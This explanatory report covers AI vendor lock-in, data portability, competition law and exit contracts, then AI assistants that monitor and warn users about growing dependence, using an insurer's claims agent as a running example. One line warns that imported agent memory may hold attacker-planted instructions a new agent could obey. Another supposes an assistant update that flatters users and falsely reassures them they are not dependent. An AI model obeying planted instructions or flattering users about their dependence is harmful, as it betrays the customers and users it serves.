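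These tools are mainly a risk to the insurer. If a handler has used a personal chatbot to draft letters, the chatbot's memory may contain customers' medical details, and moving that memory to a new service sends those details to another company.

### Competition law and the cloud

The Digital Markets Act places stronger duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms the European Commission designates. A gatekeeper must let users transfer their data free of charge, with continuous, real-time access, and must not obstruct them from switching between services that run on its platform. These duties apply only to the services the Commission names. The Act's list of possible services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but no separate category for AI models.

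In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, even though those services had not met the Act's usual thresholds. It aimed to finish within about a year. It also opened a third investigation into whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing, a reasonable question because the drafters mostly had app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. Many businesses reach AI models through these clouds, so a designation could make it easier for them to move their data to another provider, but it would not make two models interchangeable.

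A cloud investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well, partly because fees for moving data out and technical differences between providers make switching hard. The inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on each company. This would first require a further investigation of each. Until there are binding rules, the insurer in London depends on its contract and on whatever terms providers choose to extend from the EU.

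### What portability costs, and what it can't move

The cost of building an export tool is largely fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small providers. If a tool costs £200,000, a provider with 50 business customers has to recover £4,000 from each, while one with 50,000 needs only £4. A strict rule could therefore protect the large companies it was meant to expose to competition. But an exemption for small providers leaves their customers with fewer rights, and those customers may need to leave in a hurry if the provider fails. Requiring small providers to export data in a documented format, without having to build a polished tool, seems better than exempting them entirely.

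Portability also creates security risks. If a customer can download five years of claims in an afternoon, a thief with a stolen password can too. The insurer can require two people to approve a full export and alert both companies' security staff when one begins. Imported memory is also a risk, because the old agent's notes may contain hostile instructions that an attacker planted in a document it read, and the new agent might obey them months later. The insurer should therefore have the notes screened before importing them and leave out any it can't trace to a source. Two companies hold the same files during the move, so the insurer also needs confirmation that the old provider has erased its copies.

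The greatest limitation is that data is rarely what holds up a move. Suppose the insurer needs 5 working days to export its data, 30 to rebuild prompts and connections, 15 to test the result and 10 to prepare staff, one after another. That makes 60. Security approval takes 90 working days, can run alongside the technical work, and must finish before staff start preparing. The whole move therefore takes

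90 + 10 = 100 working days.

Perfect data portability might cut the export from five days to one, but the move would still take 100 days. If the insurer had already approved the second provider, the move would take 60 days and fit within the roughly 65 working days that the Data Act's notice and transition periods allow. Without that approval, the insurer has to extend the transition and pay two providers for longer.

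All of these periods are useful only if the old provider is still operating and allowed to serve the customer. In the dispute over export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A right to two months' notice and a 30-day transition would not have helped a customer during those 18 days. The customer would have needed a second model that had already passed the customer's tests and security review, or people who could do the work.

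## Why providers gain from lock-in and whether they owe customers a way out

An AI provider has little commercial reason to help a customer prepare a second model or keep staff who can do the work themselves, because a customer that can't easily leave will pay more to stay.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) traces switching costs to investments a customer has made in its current seller and would have to repeat with a new one. Suppose leaving would cost the insurer £600,000: £100,000 for technical work, £150,000 for security approval and running two services side by side, £50,000 for training handlers on the new model, and £300,000 still owed under a minimum-spending commitment.

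A rival offers an equally good model, and the insurer compares the two over three years. If the current provider charges P pounds a year more than the rival, leaving saves 3P. The insurer stays as long as

3P ≤ 600,000, or P ≤ 200,000.

The provider can therefore charge up to £200,000 a year more than an equally good rival. If a rival charged the same price for a model worth £150,000 a year more to the insurer, the insurer would still not switch.

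Providers foresee these profits and compete for them in advance. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) lists introductory offers and price wars among the usual methods. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly offsets the later overcharge. A provider would spend £600,000 on discounts and free engineering to win the insurer, then recover it by overcharging £200,000 a year, and the insurer would end up no worse off. Farrell and Klemperer point out that this competition can even be fiercer than ordinary competition.

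In most theoretical models, switching costs raise sellers' profits and make society worse off, according to Klemperer. A seller with many captive customers would rather keep its prices high than cut them to attract new ones. Buyers who expect to pay more later are less attracted by a low price now, so sellers gain less by offering one. New sellers also struggle because they have to persuade other firms' customers to bear the cost of switching. In 2005, Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, though the limited laboratory evidence suggested that they do.

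An AI provider can overcharge a captive customer by keeping its price the same while competitors' prices fall. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the list price of any one proprietary model typically stayed the same throughout its life. An insurer that watches only for price increases would miss this kind of overcharge, so it should check every few months what a new customer would pay elsewhere for the same work.

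### What holds an AI customer in place

Klemperer advises policymakers to look hardest at incompatibility that sellers create on purpose, as when Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit. The distinction is useful for AI services because some of the work of leaving one, such as rewriting prompts, isn't something anyone chose to impose.

Lock-in from stored memory is partly the provider's choice. An agent's notes become more useful the longer it works, so leaving becomes harder even if nobody planned it. But the provider decides whether customers can export those notes and in what format.

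Customers also become tied to the tools they use to build agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on an August survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Of 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent-building tools, 52 had made them their main platform for coordinating agents. Of 45 companies that used Anthropic's tools, 17 had done the same. The samples are small, but they suggest that using a provider's tools is quite a different commitment from building everything on them.

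Committed spending ties customers down by contract. Anthropic has increasingly tried to move business customers onto multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend in return for lower prices, according to Kahn's 2026 Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has reason to want these deals, because it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of that however little its customers use. A long fixed-price contract protects the insurer if prices rise, but not if a rival's price falls, which is more likely.

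The commitment also affects when the insurer should leave. If the provider retires the model, the insurer may have to spend £80,000 adapting to its successor even if it stays. Leaving then costs only £520,000 more than staying. If the spending commitment ends at the same time, the difference falls to £220,000, and the most the provider could overcharge falls from £200,000 a year to about £73,000. An insurer that signs a minimum-spending deal should therefore try to have it end when the model is retired.

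Many customers buy their AI model through a cloud company. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and 48 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. An insurer that already uses one of these clouds may be able to add a model under its existing contract and security approval. That makes it easier to switch between models the cloud company sells, and harder to use one it doesn't. The insurer therefore depends less on the model's developer and more on the cloud company.

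When a customer's staff lose the skill to do the work themselves, the customer comes to depend on AI in general, not just on one provider. An insurer whose handlers can no longer decide claims can still make providers compete for its business, but if they all raise their prices, it has to pay. Exporting its data won't restore the handlers' skill, and a new provider has no more incentive to restore it than the old one had.

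Investors tend to see lock-in as a strength. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says the company needs to "create switching costs by becoming embedded in how those customers operate". This advice comes from outside Anthropic, so it shows what shareholders may reward rather than what the company plans to do.

### How often customers switch

Some customers switch providers easily. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of its traffic at some point. None of the ten most used models in December had been released by February.

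OpenRouter's users, however, have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably the least locked-in customers in the market. Even they were more loyal than prices and test scores would suggest. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study that the larger one replaces, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet fell but use of rival models showed no obvious change. The new Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without its reasoning mode it scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark on which Gemini scored 72.9. Fradkin could not tell whether customers stayed for qualities the benchmark did not measure, for the brand, or because their coding tools worked better with Claude.

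Using several models also gives firms only limited protection. The share of firms doing so rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90 per cent of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Their firm-level data come from Microsoft's Azure, where OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones at the time, so some of these firms may only have been trying different OpenAI models.

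Companies that use AI daily have found switching models harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by VentureBeat in which 47 per cent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Of those, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 per cent said it took more than a month. Only 13 per cent found it almost effortless. These figures may well leave out the companies that would find switching hardest, since they cover only those that switched.

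Executives also seem to underestimate the work. In a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 89 per cent had expected to be able to change AI provider within a month. Of those whose companies had tried, 42 per cent said it went smoothly, according to 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since a move can be rough and still take less than a month. In an IBM survey, about 70 per cent of executives said changing their main AI provider or model would be difficult, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026). IBM and Zapier both sell to companies that worry about this, so their numbers deserve some caution.

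About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, according to its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The company warns investors that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, equal to only about four months of revenue at the pace of the first half, so most of its future sales depend on customers choosing to stay.

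Customers may also be quick to send new work elsewhere. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. But revenue still rose 45 per cent that quarter, which does not suggest that customers left in large numbers.

On this evidence, most customers are legally free to leave, and developers who have prepared to switch do so readily. A company with an established application can expect switching to take weeks or months of work, as the Pentagon found when it removed Claude. None of these figures covers handing the work back to people.

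### Exit terms, escrow and loyalty

The most practical protection is a contract that the insurer negotiates before it depends on the provider. 商傳媒 reports that experts advise settling in advance how the customer will get its data back, how the provider will hand over work in progress, and how much notice it must give before retiring a model. The notice period should be longer than the time the insurer needs to move. If changing provider takes 100 working days, or nearly five months, 30 days' notice would be of little use and six months would be about right. The contract should also set a price for exit help, because otherwise the provider can set it when the insurer has no time to argue.

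Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts altogether. In the insurer's case, refusing the minimum spend would halve the cost of leaving, and therefore halve the most the provider could overcharge. A small customer may not get such terms, and TechRadar points out that no contract can guarantee access if a government cuts it off.

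Escrow would give the insurer a fallback if the provider failed. In ordinary software escrow, a neutral company holds the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This would work well for the claims agent's own code if an outside developer wrote it. The underlying model is much harder to put in escrow because its weights are probably the provider's most valuable secret, a stolen copy could be dangerous, and the insurer would need expensive computers to run it. A cloud company that already hosts the model could instead agree to keep it running for six months after the provider fails, without giving the weights to anyone.

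A duty of loyalty would go further. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty for companies that hold people's personal data. An AI provider with this duty could not design a memory system to be hard to leave, and its assistant could not hide from a customer who asked for advice that a rival's model was cheaper. The duty makes most sense for people who confide in a chatbot and cannot negotiate with its owner. Courts are likely to tell a business customer with its own lawyers, such as an insurer, that it should have bargained for the terms it wanted.

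### A right to send one's own agent

The platform on which an AI agent works can also tie a customer to that agent. Suppose the insurer books repairs through a website that offers its own AI agent and blocks all others. To change agents, the insurer would have to stop using the website. *Delegation Rights* proposes separating the choice of agent from the choice of platform. Account holders could authorise an automated agent to do anything they may do by hand, within the account's existing permissions and under the holder's identity, and could withdraw that authority at any time.

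The paper is mainly about who will invest. Suppose the insurer and an outside developer could spend £60,000 adapting an agent to the repair website, and the agent would then save them £100,000. If the website's owner can block the agent once they have spent the money, the owner can demand a share of the savings, which economists call hold-up. If the insurer and developer expect an equal split, they won't build the agent, because their £50,000 share would be less than the £60,000 they spent.

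If the insurer had an unconditional right to use the agent, the insurer and the developer would keep the whole £100,000, so they would build it. But an agent can overload a website or expose other people's data. If it would cause £30,000 of harm, precautions costing £10,000 would prevent that harm, and the developer would bear only £5,000 of it, the developer would skip the precautions.

*Delegation Rights* therefore compares these two rules with a conditional one, certified delegation. Under this rule, the website must admit any agent that meets set standards on matters such as security, audit records and traffic limits, and may refuse any other. In this example, the insurer and the developer would pay for the precautions and still gain £30,000. Society as a whole would gain only £10,000 under an unconditional right, and nothing if the website had a veto.

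These numbers are invented, and the paper likewise presents its own simulations as illustrations. Its model also includes the platform's investment in security and fraud prevention, so the results tend to favour platform control over openness where identity checks or other people's privacy matter most. The model's results also depend on a certifier who is competent and hard to capture. An incumbent that helped to write the standards could make them too expensive for newcomers to meet.

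The right would let the insurer replace an agent without replacing every service the agent uses. It would not move the old agent's memory to the new one, since the paper treats data portability as a separate matter.

### The case against a duty

Much of what makes an AI service hard to leave also makes it good. An agent that remembers the insurer's customers and works smoothly with the insurer's payment system saves claims handlers time every day. A provider required to keep everything interchangeable might offer only features that all its rivals could match. This is a fair objection to requiring identical products, but it doesn't excuse a provider for keeping a customer's notes in an unreadable format.

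Openness may also weaken investment. If a provider expects to recover £600,000 from the insurer, it can afford to build the connection to the claims system for free. If leaving costs half as much, the provider can recover only £300,000, so it will offer less up front. Some customers would prefer the original deal, but they could still pay for the engineering directly, and they would then know its price. *Delegation Rights* shows that openness can also increase investment, because customers and outside developers invest more when a platform can't shut them out.

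The remaining objection is that competition will give customers a way out even if providers have no duty to offer one. The economist DeLong, in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, calls AI companies' defences against rivals shallow because nothing stops a competitor from offering a nearly equivalent model. But he warns that he once made the same prediction about Google and Facebook and was badly wrong.

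The evidence from OpenRouter supports this objection for customers who stay able to switch providers, but the objection is weaker for other customers. An early bargain compensates customers for later overcharging only if they foresee the cost of leaving when they choose a provider, and Zapier's survey suggests that many don't. Klemperer therefore emphasises information and protection against deception, and only cautiously favours compatibility rules. Competition for the insurer's business also doesn't directly help its claimants, who suffer if the insurer can't leave a provider whose model has got worse.

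Providers seem to have a modest duty not to obstruct customers who leave and to disclose in advance what leaving involves. They can do both without making their product worse.

### Who would enforce it

A customer can sue for breach of contract, but a judgment two years later won't help an insurer that has to switch providers this spring. Withholding payment works faster. The insurer could hold back the last £100,000 of the provider's fees until it has loaded the exported data into another system and checked that nothing is missing. Regulators are better placed to act for consumers and small firms, though a competition authority may take years to investigate one company. A financial regulator can act indirectly by refusing to let insurers rely on a provider that offers no workable exit.

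A duty of loyalty would be harder to enforce, because the provider's directors also answer to its owners. Lina Khan and David Pozen made this objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. Anthropic is a partial exception. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated public purpose. The company can therefore give up some sales for its customers' good, but customers can't sue to enforce the balance, because Delaware law reserves that right for stockholders with a large enough holding.

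The law sometimes requires a business to limit its sales. British lenders must check that borrowers can afford to repay, and a pub may not serve someone who is drunk. In both cases the seller can see, or find out, when to stop. An AI provider can't easily tell whether an insurer has enough trained claims handlers, and it loses money by asking. If the insurer's staff decide 5 per cent of claims by hand to stay in practice, the provider loses roughly 5 per cent of what it earns from the insurer's claims.

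A rule that made providers ration their service would therefore be hard to write and easy to evade. The insurer knows its own staff, so it should be responsible for keeping enough of them practised at handling claims. A provider could more reasonably be required to tell the insurer what it can see, for instance that handlers have approved every draft for a month without opening the files.

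## AI assistants that warn their users about growing dependence

An AI assistant could give that kind of notice itself. Its logs record how often people turn to it, which tasks they hand over and how much of its work they change before using it. Few people could say when they stopped trying a problem themselves before asking for help, but the assistant could often use its logs to date the change to within a week. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants could periodically check in with their users. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) proposes assistants that detect over-reliance and suggest a break.

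Like override rates, however, the logs are only grounds for suspecting dependence. A handler who approves every draft may be an expert who agrees with it or a beginner who can't judge it, and the only way to find out is to see how the handler works unaided.

### Designing the monitor

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance from dependency. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer or delegating something one shouldn't. Dependency is a longer pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. If the insurer's agent were always right, its handlers would never accept a wrong answer from it, but they could still forget how to decide a claim. A monitor that checked only for missed errors would miss this loss of skill.

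Individuals and organisations need different monitors.

| Design choice | Individual user | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Occasions of use per day, range of tasks, requests for finished answers, changes made before using them | Days since each handler last decided a claim alone, drafts approved unopened, steps that only the agent performs |
| Baseline | The user's own first weeks | The demonstration before launch |
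| Threshold | A level the user chose in advance | The point at which there is just enough time to train more people |
| Recipient | The user alone | The board's risk committee |
| Help | Hints before answers, a short unaided exercise, or encouragement to talk to someone | Unaided practice, recruitment or an early drill |

A freelance programmer might at first use an assistant four times a day and rewrite 40 per cent of the code it supplies, then a year later use it 25 times a day and rewrite 5 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, a count of the alterations between a draft and the final version, as one measure of such a change. The programmer may have become dependent, but the model may also have improved, or the work may have become more routine. The monitor could therefore offer a 20-minute task of the kind the programmer used to do alone. If that goes well, the monitor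 sends no more prompts for six months. If it goes badly, the assistant could give hints before answers for a while.

In an organisation, the daily user is often the wrong person to warn. A handler can't hire colleagues or reduce the agent's share of the claims, and the Head of Claims may have earned a bonus from the savings. The board's risk committee can act if the warning comes early enough. In the earlier example, the insurer's fallback coverage dropped below 1 in the seventh month. If new handlers take four months to train, the committee needs the warning by the third month, when coverage is still about 1.3.

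Most of this monitoring doesn't need AI. The claims system can count the days since each handler last decided a claim alone, and payroll records show who has left, information the agent may not have.

### Evidence on who depends on AI

*Who's in Charge?* shows that models can search for signs of dependence across 1.5 million conversations, all held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest for "reliance and dependency". At the lowest level, people treat AI as one tool among many. In mild cases they check with it habitually or feel uncomfortable without it, in moderate cases they have difficulty functioning without it, and in severe cases they cannot function without it.

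Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, reports severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and mild dependence in about 1 in 150. Some of the severely dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 40,000 that show severe dependence.

Across everything the model rated, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones.

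The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. The study doesn't report ratings for dependence alone, but it found that more dependent users had more of these potentially harmful conversations. A company that trained its models only on ratings might therefore be rewarding dependence.

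These results have two large gaps for the insurer. The study graded each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether anyone's reliance was growing. It also counts lost skill as disempowering only if the skill affects people's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation doesn't count, and a handler forgetting how to assess a flooded house probably wouldn't either.

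Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent, but on average those 74 disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to detect dependence, such as being unable to bear losing access. Participants described more ordinary kinds of dependence: turning to a chatbot out of habit, using it to save time, and handing over their learning and decisions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

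The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and reported a larger increase in use over time. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. Some US states require a warning after three hours with a companion chatbot, but a dependent user who asks 40 quick questions a day would never receive one. Milton and colleagues do not think their results justify changing the law yet. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test anyone's skills, so some people who felt dependent may have been able to work alone.

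### What developers' rules say about reliance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's notes as quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that models should encourage teenagers to seek trusted offline support when a conversation becomes risky. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

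OpenAI also tests whether ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce unhealthy dependence. Search Engine Journal reports that an update on 3 October 2025 led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards, based on internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews. This range covers several kinds of sensitive conversation, and it measures ChatGPT's replies, not whether users became less dependent.

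Claude's Constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve. When people come to Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while caring that they have other sources of it. This rule is sensible for individuals but works less well for the insurer, because every handler could sincerely endorse relying on the agent while the department loses its fallback. Anthropic also says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

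Both companies offer learning modes, which guide users with questions instead of simply answering. The best support for this approach is still Bastani and colleagues' experiment with hints. But users can turn off a learning mode as soon as it becomes annoying. OpenAI has also added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. If Milton and colleagues' survey is right about session length, the reminders will miss many people who feel dependent.

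### Training assistants to preserve people's power

A warning comes only after dependence has begun to grow. Some researchers instead want to train assistants to keep people able to act, and they need a number for the assistant to increase. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined one such number, empowerment, as the most information that someone's actions can carry into the future state of the world:

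E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's action and S′ is the resulting situation. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among actions. If each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about, so it is 3 bits for someone who can bring about 8 results and 5 bits for someone who can bring about 32.

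*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained on a version of this objective. The assistant writes the predictable parts and leaves important choices to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a conventional assistant 78 per cent of the time. That preference does not show whether they stayed able to program alone.

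Ordinary empowerment has a flaw as a measure of reversibility, because it treats the assistant as a permanent part of the world. Suppose a handler could at first bring about 16 different results alone (4 bits) and 64 with the agent (6 bits). A year later, the handler can bring about only 4 alone (2 bits) but 128 with the agent (7 bits). The objective records a gain of one bit, although the handler has lost two bits of unaided power. An objective suited to reversibility would add a floor:

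maximise E(with the assistant), subject to E(without the assistant) ≥ a set minimum.

Estimating the unaided value again requires people to do some work without the assistant.

Present training methods do little to maintain such a floor. *Who's in Charge?* tested a standard preference model, which predicts which replies people will like and is used to train assistants. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did little to change the share that were disempowering. The paper therefore calls for preference models that explicitly reward empowerment.

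### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 users, of whom 5 per cent, or 500, are dependent. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it finds 400 of them and misses 100. It has a specificity of 90 per cent, so it correctly clears nine tenths of the other 9,500 users but flags 950. In total it flags

400 + 950 = 1,350 people,

of whom only 400, or 30 per cent, are dependent. Seven out of ten warnings go to people who don't need them.

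Repeated checks make a false warning more likely. If a detector with a 10 per cent false-positive rate runs every month and its errors are independent, a user who is not dependent has a 72 per cent chance of at least one false warning in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). In practice, the detector would probably misclassify the same heavy users repeatedly.

An even larger share of flags are false when the problem is rarer. At the rate Anthropic found, 400 in a million conversations would show severe dependence. The same detector would flag 320 of them, along with nearly 100,000 conversations without it, so about one flag in 313 would be right.

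A follow-up test can remove most of the false flags. If each of the 1,350 flagged users tries a task without AI, and this test is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated errors, 320 dependent users and 95 others will remain flagged. About 77 per cent of the remaining flags are then correct, although the two stages together miss 180 of the 500 dependent users. Unaided work is useful here because it provides a different kind of evidence, whereas a second model reading the same logs would probably repeat many of the first model's mistakes.

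How accurate the monitor must be depends on what happens after it raises a flag. Offering a hint to 950 people who don't need it wastes a few minutes of their time, but locking them out could make some of them lose a day's work. For the insurer, a false alarm means holding a drill earlier than necessary.

### Warnings that people ignore

Chalkidis and Søgaard distinguish soft measures, where the assistant suggests that a user disengage, from hard ones, where the system enforces a limit. They expect many people to ignore the soft ones, as smokers and gamblers ignore health notices. The other studies give some support for this. The 74 young adults who felt dependent already knew it, so a warning would add little. In *Who's in Charge?*, some severely dependent users avoided other sources of support even when Claude recommended them, and some kept returning after saying they would act independently.

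A hard limit could stop the assistant from responding after a set amount of use, as free plans already do for commercial reasons. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that China's internet regulator has announced provisional rules for human-like AI that include usage limits. Users would find such a limit difficult to ignore, though they could easily get round it by opening a different chatbot. It would also cut off people who have good reasons for heavy use.

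Quotas suit employers better, because employers control which tools their staff use. Withdrawing the insurer's agent from a random 5 per cent of claims works as a quota, and it also shows how staff perform without the agent, which can't be learned from logs.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose "critical AI feedback", in which the assistant asks the user to think before it supplies a full answer. They demonstrated it by adding a short instruction to the model DeepSeek V3.2. When asked for a recipe, the model replied with questions that might prompt the user to check the fridge. They present this as a toy example and did not test whether it helps users keep a skill.

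### Paternalism and privacy

Many adults have good reasons to depend on an assistant. Someone with a disability may need one as others need a wheelchair, and a monthly warning would be insulting. Letting users set their own thresholds would largely solve this problem. The programmer could ask for a warning after a month without writing a test unaided, and someone else could ask for none. But the people who most need a warning may never set one up, so a mild default that anyone can switch off seems a reasonable compromise.

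The objection has much less force for the insurer, because most of the risk falls on its customers.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a monitor of growing dependence needs months of a user's history. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists measures for AI developers that show the conflict, including identifying vulnerable users from their behaviour across several sessions and collecting only the data that a stated purpose requires. In one of its training exercises, a panicking user has asked a chatbot for privacy, and trainees discuss whether the chatbot should alert a teacher, parent or doctor. The exercise has no single correct answer. Growing dependence is rarely an emergency, so a monitor should normally tell only the user. It could also store daily counts on the user's device instead of whole conversations.

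A report that names a handler as dependent on the agent could get that person fired. Handlers who feared this would soon make trivial edits to every draft to look less dependent. The board needs only the department's totals, and managers can arrange practice for everyone without knowing who relies on the agent most.

The insurer also has a commercial reason to keep these reports from its provider, which could use them to judge how high a price the insurer would have to accept.

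### Who should run the monitor

A provider that runs the monitor has a reason to set the threshold for warnings too high, since it earns less when customers do more for themselves. Users may also object to being warned, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests. Even an honest provider could have a faulty monitor. For example, an update that made an assistant flatter its users might also lead it to reassure them that they were not dependent. People who rely on the assistant to notice their dependence are also delegating one more judgement to it.

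An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running the monitor itself. The insurer's internal auditors can compare the log from its gateway with staff records. This arrangement still works if the insurer changes provider.

An individual has no internal auditors, and an outside monitoring company would need access to private conversations. It may be better to let the provider run the monitor and have an outside auditor test it. The auditor could create simulated users whose reliance grows on a known schedule, then check whether the warnings arrive on time. This would reveal a warning threshold that was set too high without giving the auditor anyone's real conversations.

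### Whether warnings keep people able to work alone

None of these studies shows that warnings preserve users' ability to work without AI. *Who's in Charge?* observed conversations, Milton and colleagues collected people's accounts, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say their proposals still need testing. A convincing trial would give warnings to half of the participants, chosen at random, and test everyone without AI several months later.

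The insurer could run such a trial with its 30 remaining handlers, but it would learn little. Suppose their unaided output averages eight claims a day, with a standard deviation of two. Comparing two groups of 15 would reliably detect only a difference of about two claims a day, or a quarter of that average. A provider could recruit 1,500 consenting users for each group and detect a difference a tenth as large. The provider would also have to track who drops out, because the most dependent users may be the least willing to take a test without AI.

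Without such results, the insurer should treat a warning as a reason to hold its next drill early, but it should never count a lack of warnings as a passed drill.
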